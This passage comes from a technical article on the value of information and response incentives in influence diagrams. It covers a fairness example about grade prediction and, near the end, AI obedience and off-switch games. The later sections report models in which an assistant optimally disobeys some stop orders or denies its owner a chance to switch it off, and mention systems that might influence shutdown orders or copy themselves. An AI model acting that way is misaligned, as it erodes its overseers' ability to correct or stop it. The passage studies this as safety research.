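| Reads the order and names that well | 10 | 0.99 | 10.99 |
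| Names the well in the logbook | 9.95 | 1 | 10.95 |
| Always names well 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

In the second row, the scout still describes the well in the order. When the logbook is wrong, she applies his description to the other well and is right only half the time, which lowers her expected utility by 0.05. In the third row, he always describes well 1. No other policy without the order does better than 10.95, so the order is worth 0.04 to her.

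If the logbook is wrong with probability e, where e is less than a half, the order is worth the smaller of 4e and 0.5 − e. The order is worth nothing when the logbook is perfect, and it is worth the most, 0.4, when the logbook is wrong 10% of the time. If the logbook is wrong more often than that, she does better to ignore it and always ask about the same well.

### Information hidden in other decisions

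Noise doesn't always help. Carey and colleagues add two more decisions to the graph. We can think of these as two clerks who each write a note naming a well. They are meant to copy the logbook, and the bonus now depends on what they write. The leader can read both notes.

If the wells are numbered 0 and 1, each note is a bit. Suppose the first clerk writes a bit x, and the second, who has seen both the order and the first note, writes x ⊕ O. The leader can combine the notes to get x ⊕ (x ⊕ O) = O. She then knows which well the order named without reading it, and the noise in the logbook no longer hides anything.

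Carey and colleagues call this superimposing the value of O on the other decisions. They give a policy that they say attains the maximum of 11 without the link from the order to the leader. Its first note is O ⊕ O, which is always 0, so the second is O.

The details are slightly inconsistent in Carey's thesis, which includes the paper as a chapter. There, the bonus depends on whether the leader names the well in the first note. Under the stated policy, that note always says 0, and she names the well in the order. The first note therefore matches the well only half the time, so the expected utility is 10.5. It would be 11 if the bonus depended on the second note instead.

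The mistake is easy to repair without changing the utility. If the first clerk writes O and the second writes 0, the leader can still recover O, and the first note now names the same well as she does. This gives 11 if the first clerk can see the order, which the stated policy also assumes. The order is therefore immaterial to the leader in this model, as Carey and colleagues concluded.

If each clerk were allowed only one possible note, the clerks could not pass on the order. But the bonus would then no longer depend on the logbook. The leader would get it whenever she named one particular well, so she could always ask the scout about that well and ignore the order.

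### A failed construction is not a proof

The order is immaterial in the model with the clerks, but that doesn't show it is immaterial in every model with the same graph. The coin was also immaterial in the exclusive-or model for the leader who sees a flare, but it was material to her in another model, where the scout had more to report than his flare could convey. The first model with the logbook also failed to show materiality, until Carey and colleagues changed the scout's message and added noise.

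To prove that the order is immaterial whatever the numbers, one would have to take any compatible model and any optimal policy and show how the leader could do equally well without the order. The argument about the imaginary song does this for the two friends. A similar argument for a link that Lee and Bareinboim's theorem keeps would prove that the theorem is incomplete. To prove it complete, one would have to find, for every link it keeps, a model in which the observation is material.

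Nobody has done either for the graph with the clerks. Carey and colleagues think that solving it will take new ideas, and that such graphs could help to show that the theorem is incomplete, if it is. The general question was still open when they published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. There seems to be no later proof or counterexample, although one in different terminology would be easy to miss. For now, it is safer to keep a link whose status is unknown, because an unnecessary observation only makes the search for a policy longer, while removing a material one lowers the best expected utility the agent can attain.

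## What a graph leaves undecided, and how to compute materiality in a given model

If a complete graphical test keeps the link from an observation to a decision, the observation is material in at least one model with that graph, but perhaps not in the model we care about. In the umbrella diagram, for example, the forecast is requisite, but a forecast with 60% accuracy does not raise the woman's best attainable expected utility.

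### Zero value is common

One might expect such cases to be rare coincidences, as they are for independence. For example, a light that comes on when two coins match is independent of the first coin only if the second is exactly fair.

The forecast would still be worth exactly zero if the utilities were slightly different. Cases with a dry forecast contribute 36.4 to the woman's expected utility if she carries the umbrella and 36 if she leaves it, so she carries it, though the margin is small. Every utility in the model could be wrong by 0.38 in the least favourable direction, and she would still carry the umbrella after either forecast.

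The same is true whenever one choice is strictly best after everything the agent might observe. Expected utilities change continuously with the numbers in the model, so that choice stays best if the change is small enough. A positive value also stays positive under small enough changes. The result is sensitive to small changes when choices tie, as they do when a forecast's accuracy is exactly 28/46.

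If the probability of rain and the forecast's accuracy are picked at random between 0 and 1, and the worth of a day with an umbrella at random between 0 and 100, the forecast is immaterial in about 61% of the resulting models. It is material only if one of its messages would make the woman carry the umbrella and the other would make her leave it, which happens with probability 2 ln 2 − 1, or about 39%. Yet the forecast has probability zero of being independent of the weather, since that requires an accuracy of exactly 0.5 or certain weather.

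### What arrows can't show

An arrow can't show that one variable affects another only in some circumstances. For example, a woman decides each day how far to run (D). A display in her office (O) shows the day's air pollution (Q) on weekdays and is blank at weekends. She runs indoors on weekdays and outdoors at weekends, so pollution affects her utility only at weekends. She always knows what day it is.

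The display is requisite because the path O ← Q → U is open. But the arrow Q → U has no effect on weekdays and Q → O has none at weekends, so the display is immaterial whatever the other numbers in the model are. This is an example of context-specific independence. *Lazy Evaluation of Symmetric Bayesian Decision Problems* (2013, originally 1999) notes that researchers had methods for exploiting it in networks without decisions but had done very little to develop similar methods for influence diagrams.

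Exact copies cause a different problem. If we draw an arrow from the weather to each of two identical sensors, both are requisite. Since the second sensor always shows the same as the first, we could draw its arrow from the first sensor instead of from the weather. This graph fits the same probabilities and proves that the second sensor is immaterial. If we swap the sensors, the graph proves that the first is immaterial. No correct graph can prove both, because an agent with one decision can give up all her nonrequisite observations together without loss, and losing both sensors would lower the woman's best attainable expected utility by 18.

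We also can't tell from a graph how much an observation is worth. Multiplying every utility by 1,000 multiplies the observation's value by 1,000 but leaves the graph unchanged.

### Missing arrows

A graphical proof that an observation is immaterial may fail if the graph is missing an arrow. Suppose the woman looks at the morning sky before deciding about her umbrella. Half of all mornings are cloudy, and it rains later on 60% of cloudy days and 20% of clear ones. An analyst thinks the forecaster has looked only at the same sky. He draws arrows from the sky to the forecast and to the afternoon's weather, but none between the weather and the forecast. In his diagram, observing the sky separates the forecast from her utility, so he concludes that the forecast is immaterial.

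In fact, the forecaster also has satellite images, and the forecast is right 80% of the time whatever the sky looks like and whether or not it rains. Without the forecast, the woman should carry her umbrella only on cloudy mornings, for an expected utility of 75. If she follows the forecast, her expected utility is 78.8, so the forecast is worth 3.8.

If the dependence the analyst overlooked is weak, he misjudges the observation's value only slightly. Suppose correcting the model changes each policy's expected utility by at most δ. Then each of the two maxima in the definition of the value of information changes by at most δ, so an observation he thought worthless is worth at most 2δ.

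An unnecessary arrow into a chance or utility node is safer than a missing one, because an arrow permits dependence without requiring it. The extra arrow might lead the analyst to keep an immaterial observation, but it won't lead him to discard a material one. Information links are an exception. If he drew a link from the afternoon's weather to the woman's decision, he would be assuming that she can see that weather in the morning, and he would again wrongly conclude that she didn't need the forecast.

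### Ranking observations without numbers

A graph can sometimes show that one observation is worth at least as much as another. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (Poh and Horvitz, 1996) compares chance variables that an agent could observe before a decision. If X d-separates Y from the utility, and the decision affects neither X nor Y, then X is worth at least as much as Y. For example, if a forecaster relies only on a barometer, the barometer reading is worth at least as much as the forecast. As with Blackwell's garblings, someone who knows X can produce an imitation of Y that is just as useful to her.

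The theorem is stated with a strict inequality, but the proof shows only that X is worth at least as much. For example, a 60%-accurate forecast and a misprinted copy of it are both worth zero to the woman with the umbrella, so the inequality is not always strict.

The method leaves many pairs unranked. One of Poh and Horvitz's examples has seven chance variables, which make 21 pairs. The method yields four comparisons, and two more follow from combining them, so 15 pairs remain unranked.

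A ranking can also change once the agent has other information. Without an encrypted message, its key is worthless and a rough guess at the contents is more useful, but someone who has the message would rather have the key. So to compare X and Y for an agent who already has other observations, we need X to separate Y from the utility given those observations too.

Even a partial ranking can save work. If the barometer reading isn't worth its price, a forecast based only on that reading isn't worth the same price either, so we don't have to calculate the forecast's value.

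### Solving the model with and without the link

To find what an observation is actually worth, we solve the model with the link and without it, then subtract. For a single decision, both calculations can use the same table, as in the proof of Good's theorem. If g(o, s, d) is the part of the expected utility of d that comes from cases in which the agent would see o and her other observations s, then

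VoI(O, D) = Σ_s [Σ_o max_d g(o, s, d) − max_d Σ_o g(o, s, d)].

In a large diagram, a single table would have too many entries. A junction tree avoids this by dividing the variables into overlapping clusters, each with its own smaller table. The calculation works from the outer clusters towards a central one, the root, removing chance variables by summing over them and decisions by maximising over them. The order matters because swapping a sum and a maximum can change the result. If the agent observes O before an earlier decision, the calculation has to sum over O later.

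In *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams*, Dittmer and Jensen add O to the clusters between the two places where the calculation might remove it, so one tree works for both cases. But this multiplies the size of each enlarged table by the number of values of O. If we compare never observing O with observing it before the first of a strict sequence of decisions, every table grows, and Dittmer and Jensen acknowledge that the method then saves very little.

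Shachter keeps the original tree. His method fixes O at each of its values in turn, repeats the affected part of the calculation, and sums the results after optimising the decision. This takes the same amount of work but avoids storing the larger tables. He also makes the tree smaller by first finding which observations are requisite for each decision. In one of his examples, the agent knows five variables before her last decision, but only one is requisite.

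For a single decision with many possible tests, Dittmer and Jensen have a quicker method. They rescale utility to lie between 0 and 1 and represent it by a yes-or-no variable N, which is "yes" with probability equal to the rescaled utility. By Bayes' rule,

P(N = yes | d, o) = P(N = yes | d) P(o | N = yes, d) / P(o | d).

For example, if the woman leaves her umbrella at home after an 80%-accurate forecast of dry weather, the probability that N is "yes" is 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.56, or about 0.857, so her expected utility on the original scale is 85.7. Fixing a choice and setting N to "yes" gives the probabilities P(o | N = yes, d) for all the tests in one pass through the network. If the decision doesn't affect the tests, Dittmer and Jensen need only one such pass per choice, however many tests there are.

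### Choosing several observations together

Dittmer and Jensen's method is myopic, meaning it assumes the agent can make at most one extra observation. It would therefore assign zero value to each of two 60%-accurate forecasts, although together they are worth 2. To find the best combination, we have to consider sets of links, and 20 possible links give more than a million sets.

Terho (2022), in *Optimization of information structures in influence diagrams*, chooses the links and the policy in a single optimisation. Constraints prevent the policy from using information that the agent hasn't acquired. One way to write such a constraint is to let x be 1 if she buys the link from O and 0 if she doesn't, and require

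|π(d | o, s) − π(d | o', s)| ≤ x

for every choice d, every s and every pair of values o and o'. If x is 0, her rule has to ignore O. The optimiser subtracts the cost of each link she buys, so if the two forecasts cost 0.5 each, it would buy both for a net gain of 1.

Terho tests three sets of constraints on several problems, including an oil prospector's decision about whether to drill. Constraints on individual decision rules, like the one above, are clearly the fastest. All three can solve fairly large problems but perform worse as the problems grow.

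### Why forgetting makes the calculation harder

An agent who remembers everything can optimise her decisions one at a time, but her decision rules may become very large. Hansen, Shi and Khaled note in *A POMDP Approach to Influence Diagram Evaluation* that the computation needed to solve a diagram can grow exponentially with the length of the history. Their algorithm bases choices on the agent's current probabilities for the hidden variables instead of the full history, which can make the policy much more compact.

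Removing information links also makes the rules smaller, but Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2012), in *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams*, warn that it can make the model harder to solve, because working backward from the last decision may no longer give the best policy. To value a link, we have to solve the model without it, so we may face this difficulty even if the original graph is soluble. For example, suppose the woman with a train to catch can still remember the platform number in the morning. Her graph is soluble, but removing that link to find out what her memory is worth gives the insoluble graph in which she relies on her keys.

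*Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, shows how hard such problems can be. In one example, several people in separate rooms each decide whether to add a ball to an urn or remove one. None of them knows what the urn contains or what the others have done, and they win if the urn ends up empty.

For diagrams with this structure, deciding whether any policy exceeds a given expected utility is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. This is true even though nobody observes anything, no variable needs more than three values, and the graph has no loops. The proof uses the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each person's choice assigns one number to a group, and the team does best if the sums are equal.

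Deciding whether an observation is material can be just as hard. Suppose a woman can either take a sure payment of k or enter her team in such a game. If she enters, she must also call a coin toss, and she loses 1 if she is wrong. Let M be the best expected utility the team can get from the game alone. Her best expected utility is the larger of k and M if she can see the coin, and the larger of k and M − 0.5 if she can't. The coin is therefore material exactly when M is greater than k, so a method for deciding whether it is material would also solve the hard problem.

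Approximate solutions are easier to find in some cases. Mauá and colleagues give an algorithm that gets within any chosen percentage of the optimum in polynomial time if there are fixed limits on the number of values per variable and on the graph's treewidth, which measures how far the graph is from being a tree. Without the limit on the number of values, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a good approximation unless P = NP.

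An approximation can show that an observation is material, but it usually can't show that it is immaterial. If the best policies we have found with and without the link both give an expected utility of 70, and we know only that each optimum is at most 1% higher, the observation could be worth anything from 0 to 0.7.

Exact solutions are often feasible, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. The exact algorithm in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* solved some randomly generated diagrams with as many as 10⁶⁴ policies within a 12-hour limit. On most sets of test problems, it was also faster on average than the approximate version.

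### Local searches can give the wrong value

Lauritzen and Nilsson's algorithm, single policy updating, improves one decision rule at a time. If the graph isn't soluble, the algorithm may stop at a local maximum, and subtracting one local maximum from another can give the wrong value of information. For the woman with the train to catch, remembering the platform is worth nothing, because she can use her keys as a reminder instead. But if her memory is unavailable and the algorithm stops at a policy that doesn't use the keys, it finds an expected utility of 0.5. With her memory it finds 1, so the difference wrongly gives her memory a value of 0.5.

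The calculated value can even be negative. Suppose two friends can't contact each other. The first can go to a café or to one of two cinemas, only one of which has a good film. The second can go to the café or stay at home. Their shared utility is as follows.

| | Second friend goes to the café | Second friend stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| First friend goes to the café | 10 | 0 |
| First friend sees the good film | 5 | 7 |
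| First friend sees the bad film | 0 | 0 |

Each cinema is equally likely to have the good film, and the first friend could find out which one does from a newspaper. The search starts with both friends choosing at random and updates the first friend's rule first.

Without the newspaper, going to the café gives the first friend 5 on average and going to either cinema gives him 3, so he goes to the café. The second friend joins him, and they get 10. With the newspaper, the first friend can get 6 on average by seeing the good film, so he does that instead. The second friend's best response is then to stay at home, which gives them 7, and neither can improve on this alone.

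Subtracting the results gives the newspaper a value of −3. Its true value is zero, because the friends can ignore it and meet at the café. We can avoid negative values by starting the search that includes the newspaper from the best policy we found without it, since no update lowers expected utility. But the computed value can still be wrong, as it is for the woman's memory of the platform.

### What a learner attains

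The value of information compares the best policies available with and without an observation. An agent who has to learn from limited data may not be able to identify those policies, and a material observation can then make her results worse.

Suppose the woman with the umbrella has no forecast but can see which of ten equally likely directions the wind is blowing from. The probability of rain is 0.25 for five of these directions and 0.55 for the other five. If she knew these probabilities, she would leave her umbrella at home when the wind came from one of the first five directions, and her expected utility would rise from 70 to 72.5.

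Now suppose she doesn't know the probabilities but has records of past days, with the same number for each wind direction. She leaves her umbrella at home if it rained on fewer than 30% of the relevant days. These are the past days with the same wind direction if she uses the wind, and all past days if she ignores it. The table shows her expected utility.

| | Probabilities known | 10 past days | 100 past days |
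|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the wind | 70 | 68.5 | 69.9 |
| Uses the wind | 72.5 | 66.3 | 71.0 |

With only ten days of records, she does worse if she uses the wind than if she ignores it, because each choice then depends on a single past day. With a hundred days, she does better if she uses it.

This doesn't contradict the proof that the value of information can't be negative. She could avoid the loss by starting with prior probabilities for how the wind affects the rain and updating them by Bayes' rule. The unknown chances of rain would then be hidden variables in a larger model, and her records would be observations. Good's theorem implies that she could not expect to lose by looking at the wind in that model. She does worse with the simpler method because one dry day is enough for her to leave the umbrella at home whenever the wind blows from the same direction.

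## Which causes an optimal decision must respond to: fairness and human instructions

The afternoon's weather can influence whether a woman takes her umbrella, even though she can't see it when she decides. If she follows an 80%-accurate forecast, a wet afternoon makes a wet forecast more likely, and a wet forecast makes her take the umbrella. Everitt and colleagues use the test for requisite observations to identify which causes, seen or unseen, can influence every optimal decision. They apply it to machine learning systems, whose designers may want a system to respond to some causes, such as an order to stop, but not to others, such as an applicant's race.

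### Response incentives

To define "respond" exactly, Everitt and colleagues write every variable as a fixed function of its parents and its own source of randomness. For example, the forecast depends on the weather and on whether the forecaster makes a mistake. Let ε stand for the outcomes of all these random sources. Once the agent has a policy, ε determines everything that happens, including the agent's choice, D(ε).

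An intervention on a variable X sets it to some value x and leaves ε, the policy and all other functions unchanged. D_x(ε) denotes the resulting choice. A policy responds to X if D_x(ε) differs from D(ε) for some x and some ε. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that the agent can't change her policy in response to the intervention. This differs from the value of information, where we remove a link and let her choose a new policy.

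With the 80% forecast, the woman's only optimal policy is to follow it, so the weather has a response incentive. It has no response incentive with a 60% forecast, because her only optimal policy is then to carry the umbrella every day.

The arrows have to be causal here. If we reversed the arrow between weather and forecast, no directed path would lead from the weather to her decision, and we would wrongly conclude that changing the weather couldn't change her decision.

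Carey calls materiality a special case of a response incentive, but in a particular model an observation can have either one without the other. Suppose the woman has a forecast and an exact copy made from it. The original is immaterial because she could read the copy instead. But changing the original also changes the copy. If the forecast is accurate enough to follow, every optimal policy therefore responds to the original.

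The one-time pad is an example of the reverse. An agent who has to decode Q from the encrypted message W = O ⊕ Q needs the key O, so the key is material. But changing the key also changes the encrypted message, so she still decodes the same Q and makes the same choice. Her optimal policy therefore doesn't respond to the key.

### The test and why it works

Suppose a graph has one decision, D, and we remove the links to D from all nonrequisite observations. Everitt and colleagues prove that a variable X has a response incentive in some compatible model if and only if the remaining graph contains a directed path from X to D.

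Suppose there is no such path. An agent with one decision can ignore all her nonrequisite observations at once, so some optimal policy uses only the requisite ones. Intervening on X can't change any requisite observation, since otherwise a directed path would lead from X through that observation to D. The policy therefore makes the same choice with and without the intervention, so X has no response incentive.

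For the other direction, we need a model in which every optimal policy responds to X. Suppose a woman reads the weather from a battery-powered display. The weather Q is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the battery X is always charged (X = 1), and the display shows O = X × Q. She chooses D, which is either −1 or 1, and gets a utility of D × Q. When the display is working, her only optimal policy is to match it, which always gives her a utility of 1.

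Setting X to 0 removes the battery, and the display then shows 0 in both kinds of weather. Whatever rule her policy has for this reading, it can't depend on the weather, so in at least one kind of weather she will sometimes choose differently from before. Every optimal policy therefore responds to the battery. She doesn't observe the battery, and being told its state wouldn't help her, because she already knows it is charged.

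The general proof adds such a battery to the model that makes a requisite observation material. If the info path has colliders, the hidden values multiply together as before, and setting X to 0 erases the part of the message the agent needs. Her expected utility falls from 1 to 0 whatever her policy does with the remaining observations, so at least one of her choices must change.

### Predicting grades

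Everitt and colleagues illustrate the test with a hypothetical university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction. They assume that race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The arrows are:

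- from race to high school
- from high school to education, and from education to grade
- from high school and gender to the predicted grade D
- from the grade and the predicted grade to accuracy U.

Gender is connected to accuracy only through the prediction, so it is nonrequisite and therefore immaterial in every compatible model. High school is requisite because its path to accuracy through education and the grade is open. Removing the link from gender to the prediction leaves the path from race through high school to the prediction intact, so race can have a response incentive but gender can't.

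Suppose there are two racial groups of equal size and two schools, Northside and Southside. 80% of the first group and 20% of the second go to Northside. At university, 70% of students from Northside get high grades, compared with 40% of those from Southside. The table shows the best accuracy the system can reach with different information.

| What the system sees | Best prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
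| High school | High for Northside, low for Southside | 65% |
| Race but not high school | High for the first group, low for the second | 59% |
| Neither | High for everyone | 55% |

A system that observes the school gains nothing from also observing race or gender, but its predictions still respond to race. Since 80% of one group and 20% of the other go to Northside, changing applicants' race would change the school, and therefore the prediction, for at least 60% of them.

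### Counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a decision is counterfactually fair if changing a sensitive attribute, along with everything it affects, would leave the decision the same. Formally, for an applicant with attribute a about whom the system observes s,

P(D_a' = d | s, a) = P(D = d | s, a)

for every decision d and every other value a' of the attribute. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this condition if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. With the numbers above, an optimal grade predictor is therefore counterfactually unfair with respect to race, even though it never sees race.

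They suggest withholding the high school from the system. No directed path then leads from race to the prediction, so the system can't be counterfactually unfair with respect to race, whether or not it is optimal. In the example, this lowers accuracy by ten percentage points.

The change doesn't rule out unfairness with respect to gender, which the system can still observe. If exactly half of all students got high grades, a system that predicted high grades for women and low grades for men would be right half the time, as often as any other system that can't observe the school. The absence of a response incentive shows only that at least one optimal policy is fair.

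A causal path from race doesn't prove that optimal predictions are unfair in the model we care about. If 55% of students from Southside got high grades, the best prediction would be a high grade for everyone, and the system wouldn't respond to race even if it had access to each student's school.

Withholding the school also makes race more useful. Knowing race doesn't help a system that knows the school, but it raises the accuracy of one that doesn't by four percentage points. Everitt and colleagues warn that a system may in effect gain access to a sensitive attribute through unexpected correlations with its other inputs. If the university later added applicants' postcodes, for example, the system might use them to infer race.

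People also disagree about whether counterfactual fairness is the right standard. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) discusses a system that predicts car accidents from drivers' addresses, which depend partly on race. One might argue that using addresses is reasonable despite this influence. Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness allow for this by counting a decision as unfair only if a sensitive attribute such as race affects it along a causal path we consider unfair.

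Another option they discuss is to say there is an incentive to be unfair only when the attribute has a response incentive and would also be useful to know. By this test, neither version of the grade predictor has an incentive to be unfair with respect to race. In the original version, knowing race wouldn't help, and in the version without schools, the predictions can't respond to it. The result could change if university markers discriminated by race. The system would then have a reason to use the school partly as evidence of the applicant's race, and the test would detect this.

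### Instructions the agent can ignore

Designers usually want a system that takes human instructions to have a response incentive. Suppose a cleaning robot gets utility only for the dust it collects, and it can see a stop button that its owner presses when she wants quiet. Her wish for quiet has no effect on the dust, so the button is nonrequisite and some optimal policy ignores it. If stopping means collecting less dust, every optimal policy ignores the button. If the robot also loses utility for making noise when she wants quiet, her wish is a common cause of the button press and the utility, and the button becomes requisite.

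In general, if no requisite observation carries an instruction to a single decision, some optimal policy ignores the instruction. This can fail if we replace "requisite" with "material". If the robot receives the same instruction by voice and in writing, neither message is material on its own, because the other would be enough, yet every optimal policy may respond to the instruction.

Van Merwijk and colleagues apply their test to a model from *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). In this model, a supervision POMDP, a human suggests an action (an order) at each step and an AI system decides what to do. Van Merwijk and colleagues treat the human's behaviour as fixed and let the system see only the current order. They find that every link from an order to an action remains after nonrequisite links are removed, so orders can be material. They present this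 as a formal version of the earlier paper's claim that the system "can learn about reward" through orders.

Their completeness theorem requires a soluble graph, and such a graph isn't soluble if an early action has lasting effects on the reward that the system can't observe later. But we can check the conclusion directly. Suppose the human wants either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and states which in each order. The system earns 1 for each action that matches, so it can earn 2 over two steps. If it can't see the first order, it has to guess the first action, and its expected utility falls to 1.5.

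Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a similar model in which the human also acts on the world. Van Merwijk and colleagues represent this by adding an arrow from each of her actions to the next state of the world. Since an arrow permits an effect but doesn't require one, the two-step example is still compatible with the graph, and her actions can still be material as evidence about what she wants.

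### Why a material instruction may not be obeyed

The system in these models uses the human's orders as evidence about reward, so other evidence can outweigh them. Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of papers. Half the time its owner would be glad (a utility of 1), and half the time she would be sorry (−1). Leaving the papers alone is worth 0. She glances at the pile and says "go on" or "stop", and she is right 80% of the time. On half of all days, the robot can also read the papers, and its judgement is then right 90% of the time, with errors independent of hers.

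On days when it can't read the papers, the robot should do as she says. On other days, it should follow its own judgement, because when they disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 that the robot is right. Her orders raise its expected utility from 0.2 to 0.35, so they are material. But under the optimal policy, the robot disobeys 13% of her orders to stop. If she were right only 20% of the time, her orders would be just as valuable, but the robot should do the opposite of what she said when it had no other evidence.

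The graph doesn't distinguish these cases. Everitt, Fox and colleagues acknowledge that graphical analysis can show only whether an agent has an incentive to respond, not whether it will respond appropriately.

A system can also be unsafe even if it obeys the instructions it receives. Carey notes that it might influence whether anyone tells it to shut down, or make copies of itself that remain active afterwards. He proves that, in a class of models he calls shutdown games, a system won't harm its human overseer if it is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant.

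### Several decisions and private information

Van Merwijk and colleagues left response incentives for several decisions to future work. A longer version of the 2021 paper, included in Carey's thesis, extends the definition to sets of variables. Neither of the two identical weather sensors by the door has a response incentive, because an optimal policy can ignore either one. But every optimal policy responds if we change both, so under the extended definition the pair has a response incentive. The longer version also discusses several ways to extend incentives to more than one decision.

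Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two such ways. We can hold all the decision rules fixed except one, or treat the whole policy as a single decision. The choice matters for the two office workers who share a heater. Suppose we hold the second worker's rule fixed. If he always switches the heater on when it is cold, the first can leave it alone, so the temperature has no response incentive for her. If he never touches it, she has to respond to the temperature herself. If we treat their policy as one decision, the temperature has a response incentive, but we can't say whose decision it applies to.

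*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models whether an AI system will let a human switch it off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the human and her AI assistant share a utility but observe different things. If the assistant waits before acting, the human can let it act or switch it off.

For example, suppose an assistant is about to delete some old files. It knows whether there is a backup, and the owner knows whether she needs the files. The four combinations are equally likely, and leaving the files alone is worth 0. The utility of deleting them is as follows.

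| | She doesn't need the files | She needs the files |
|---|---|---|
| There is a backup | 1 | 1 |
| There is no backup | 1 | −3 |

If the assistant always waits, the owner should switch it off whenever she needs the files, because deleting them would then be worth −1 on average. This gives them an expected utility of 0.5. If the assistant deletes the files immediately when there is a backup and waits otherwise, they get 0.75. No policy can do better, even if both of them know everything, and no other policy does as well with the information they have. So the only optimal policy sometimes denies her the chance to switch the assistant off, even though they want the same thing. If she could see whether there was a backup, the assistant could always wait and they would still get 0.75.

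This graph isn't soluble, because the owner's best rule depends on when the assistant waits. For example, if the assistant waits only when there is a backup, she should always let it act. So we can't use the completeness theorem of van Merwijk and colleagues to determine which observations can be material here.

### Systems that aren't optimal

The main objection to predicting behaviour from response incentives is that they are defined only for optimal policies, and a trained system may not be optimal for the utility in the diagram. Carey, Langlois and colleagues reply that we can use incentives to predict behaviour imperfectly without knowing how a system works, as long as it is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. They also see the analysis as a way to judge whether a training method is likely to produce unfair models, rather than whether one trained model is unfair.

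The grade example shows how capable a system has to be for the prediction to hold. A predictor that ignores the school can't be right more than 55% of the time, so any predictor with the original inputs that does better must respond to race. More generally, in any model with finitely many possibilities, if a variable has a response incentive, the best policy that doesn't respond to it falls short of the optimum by some positive amount. Any system that falls short by less must respond to that variable.

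The reply is weaker when there is no response incentive. If women happened to get better grades than men in a small set of training records, a system might learn to use gender even though an optimal one wouldn't need it. Everitt, Fox and colleagues accept that incentives are only one influence on behaviour, and list the learning algorithm and limits on computation among the others.

The diagram must also show the utility that training actually rewards and the correct causal relationships. Everitt and colleagues say that designers often know many of these relationships, because they choose what the system observes and optimises. But they may overlook others. If the university trains its system on grades from markers who favoured men, the diagram needs an arrow from gender to the recorded grade. Gender is then requisite, and the system may have an incentive to treat men and women differently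 even if they do equally good work.
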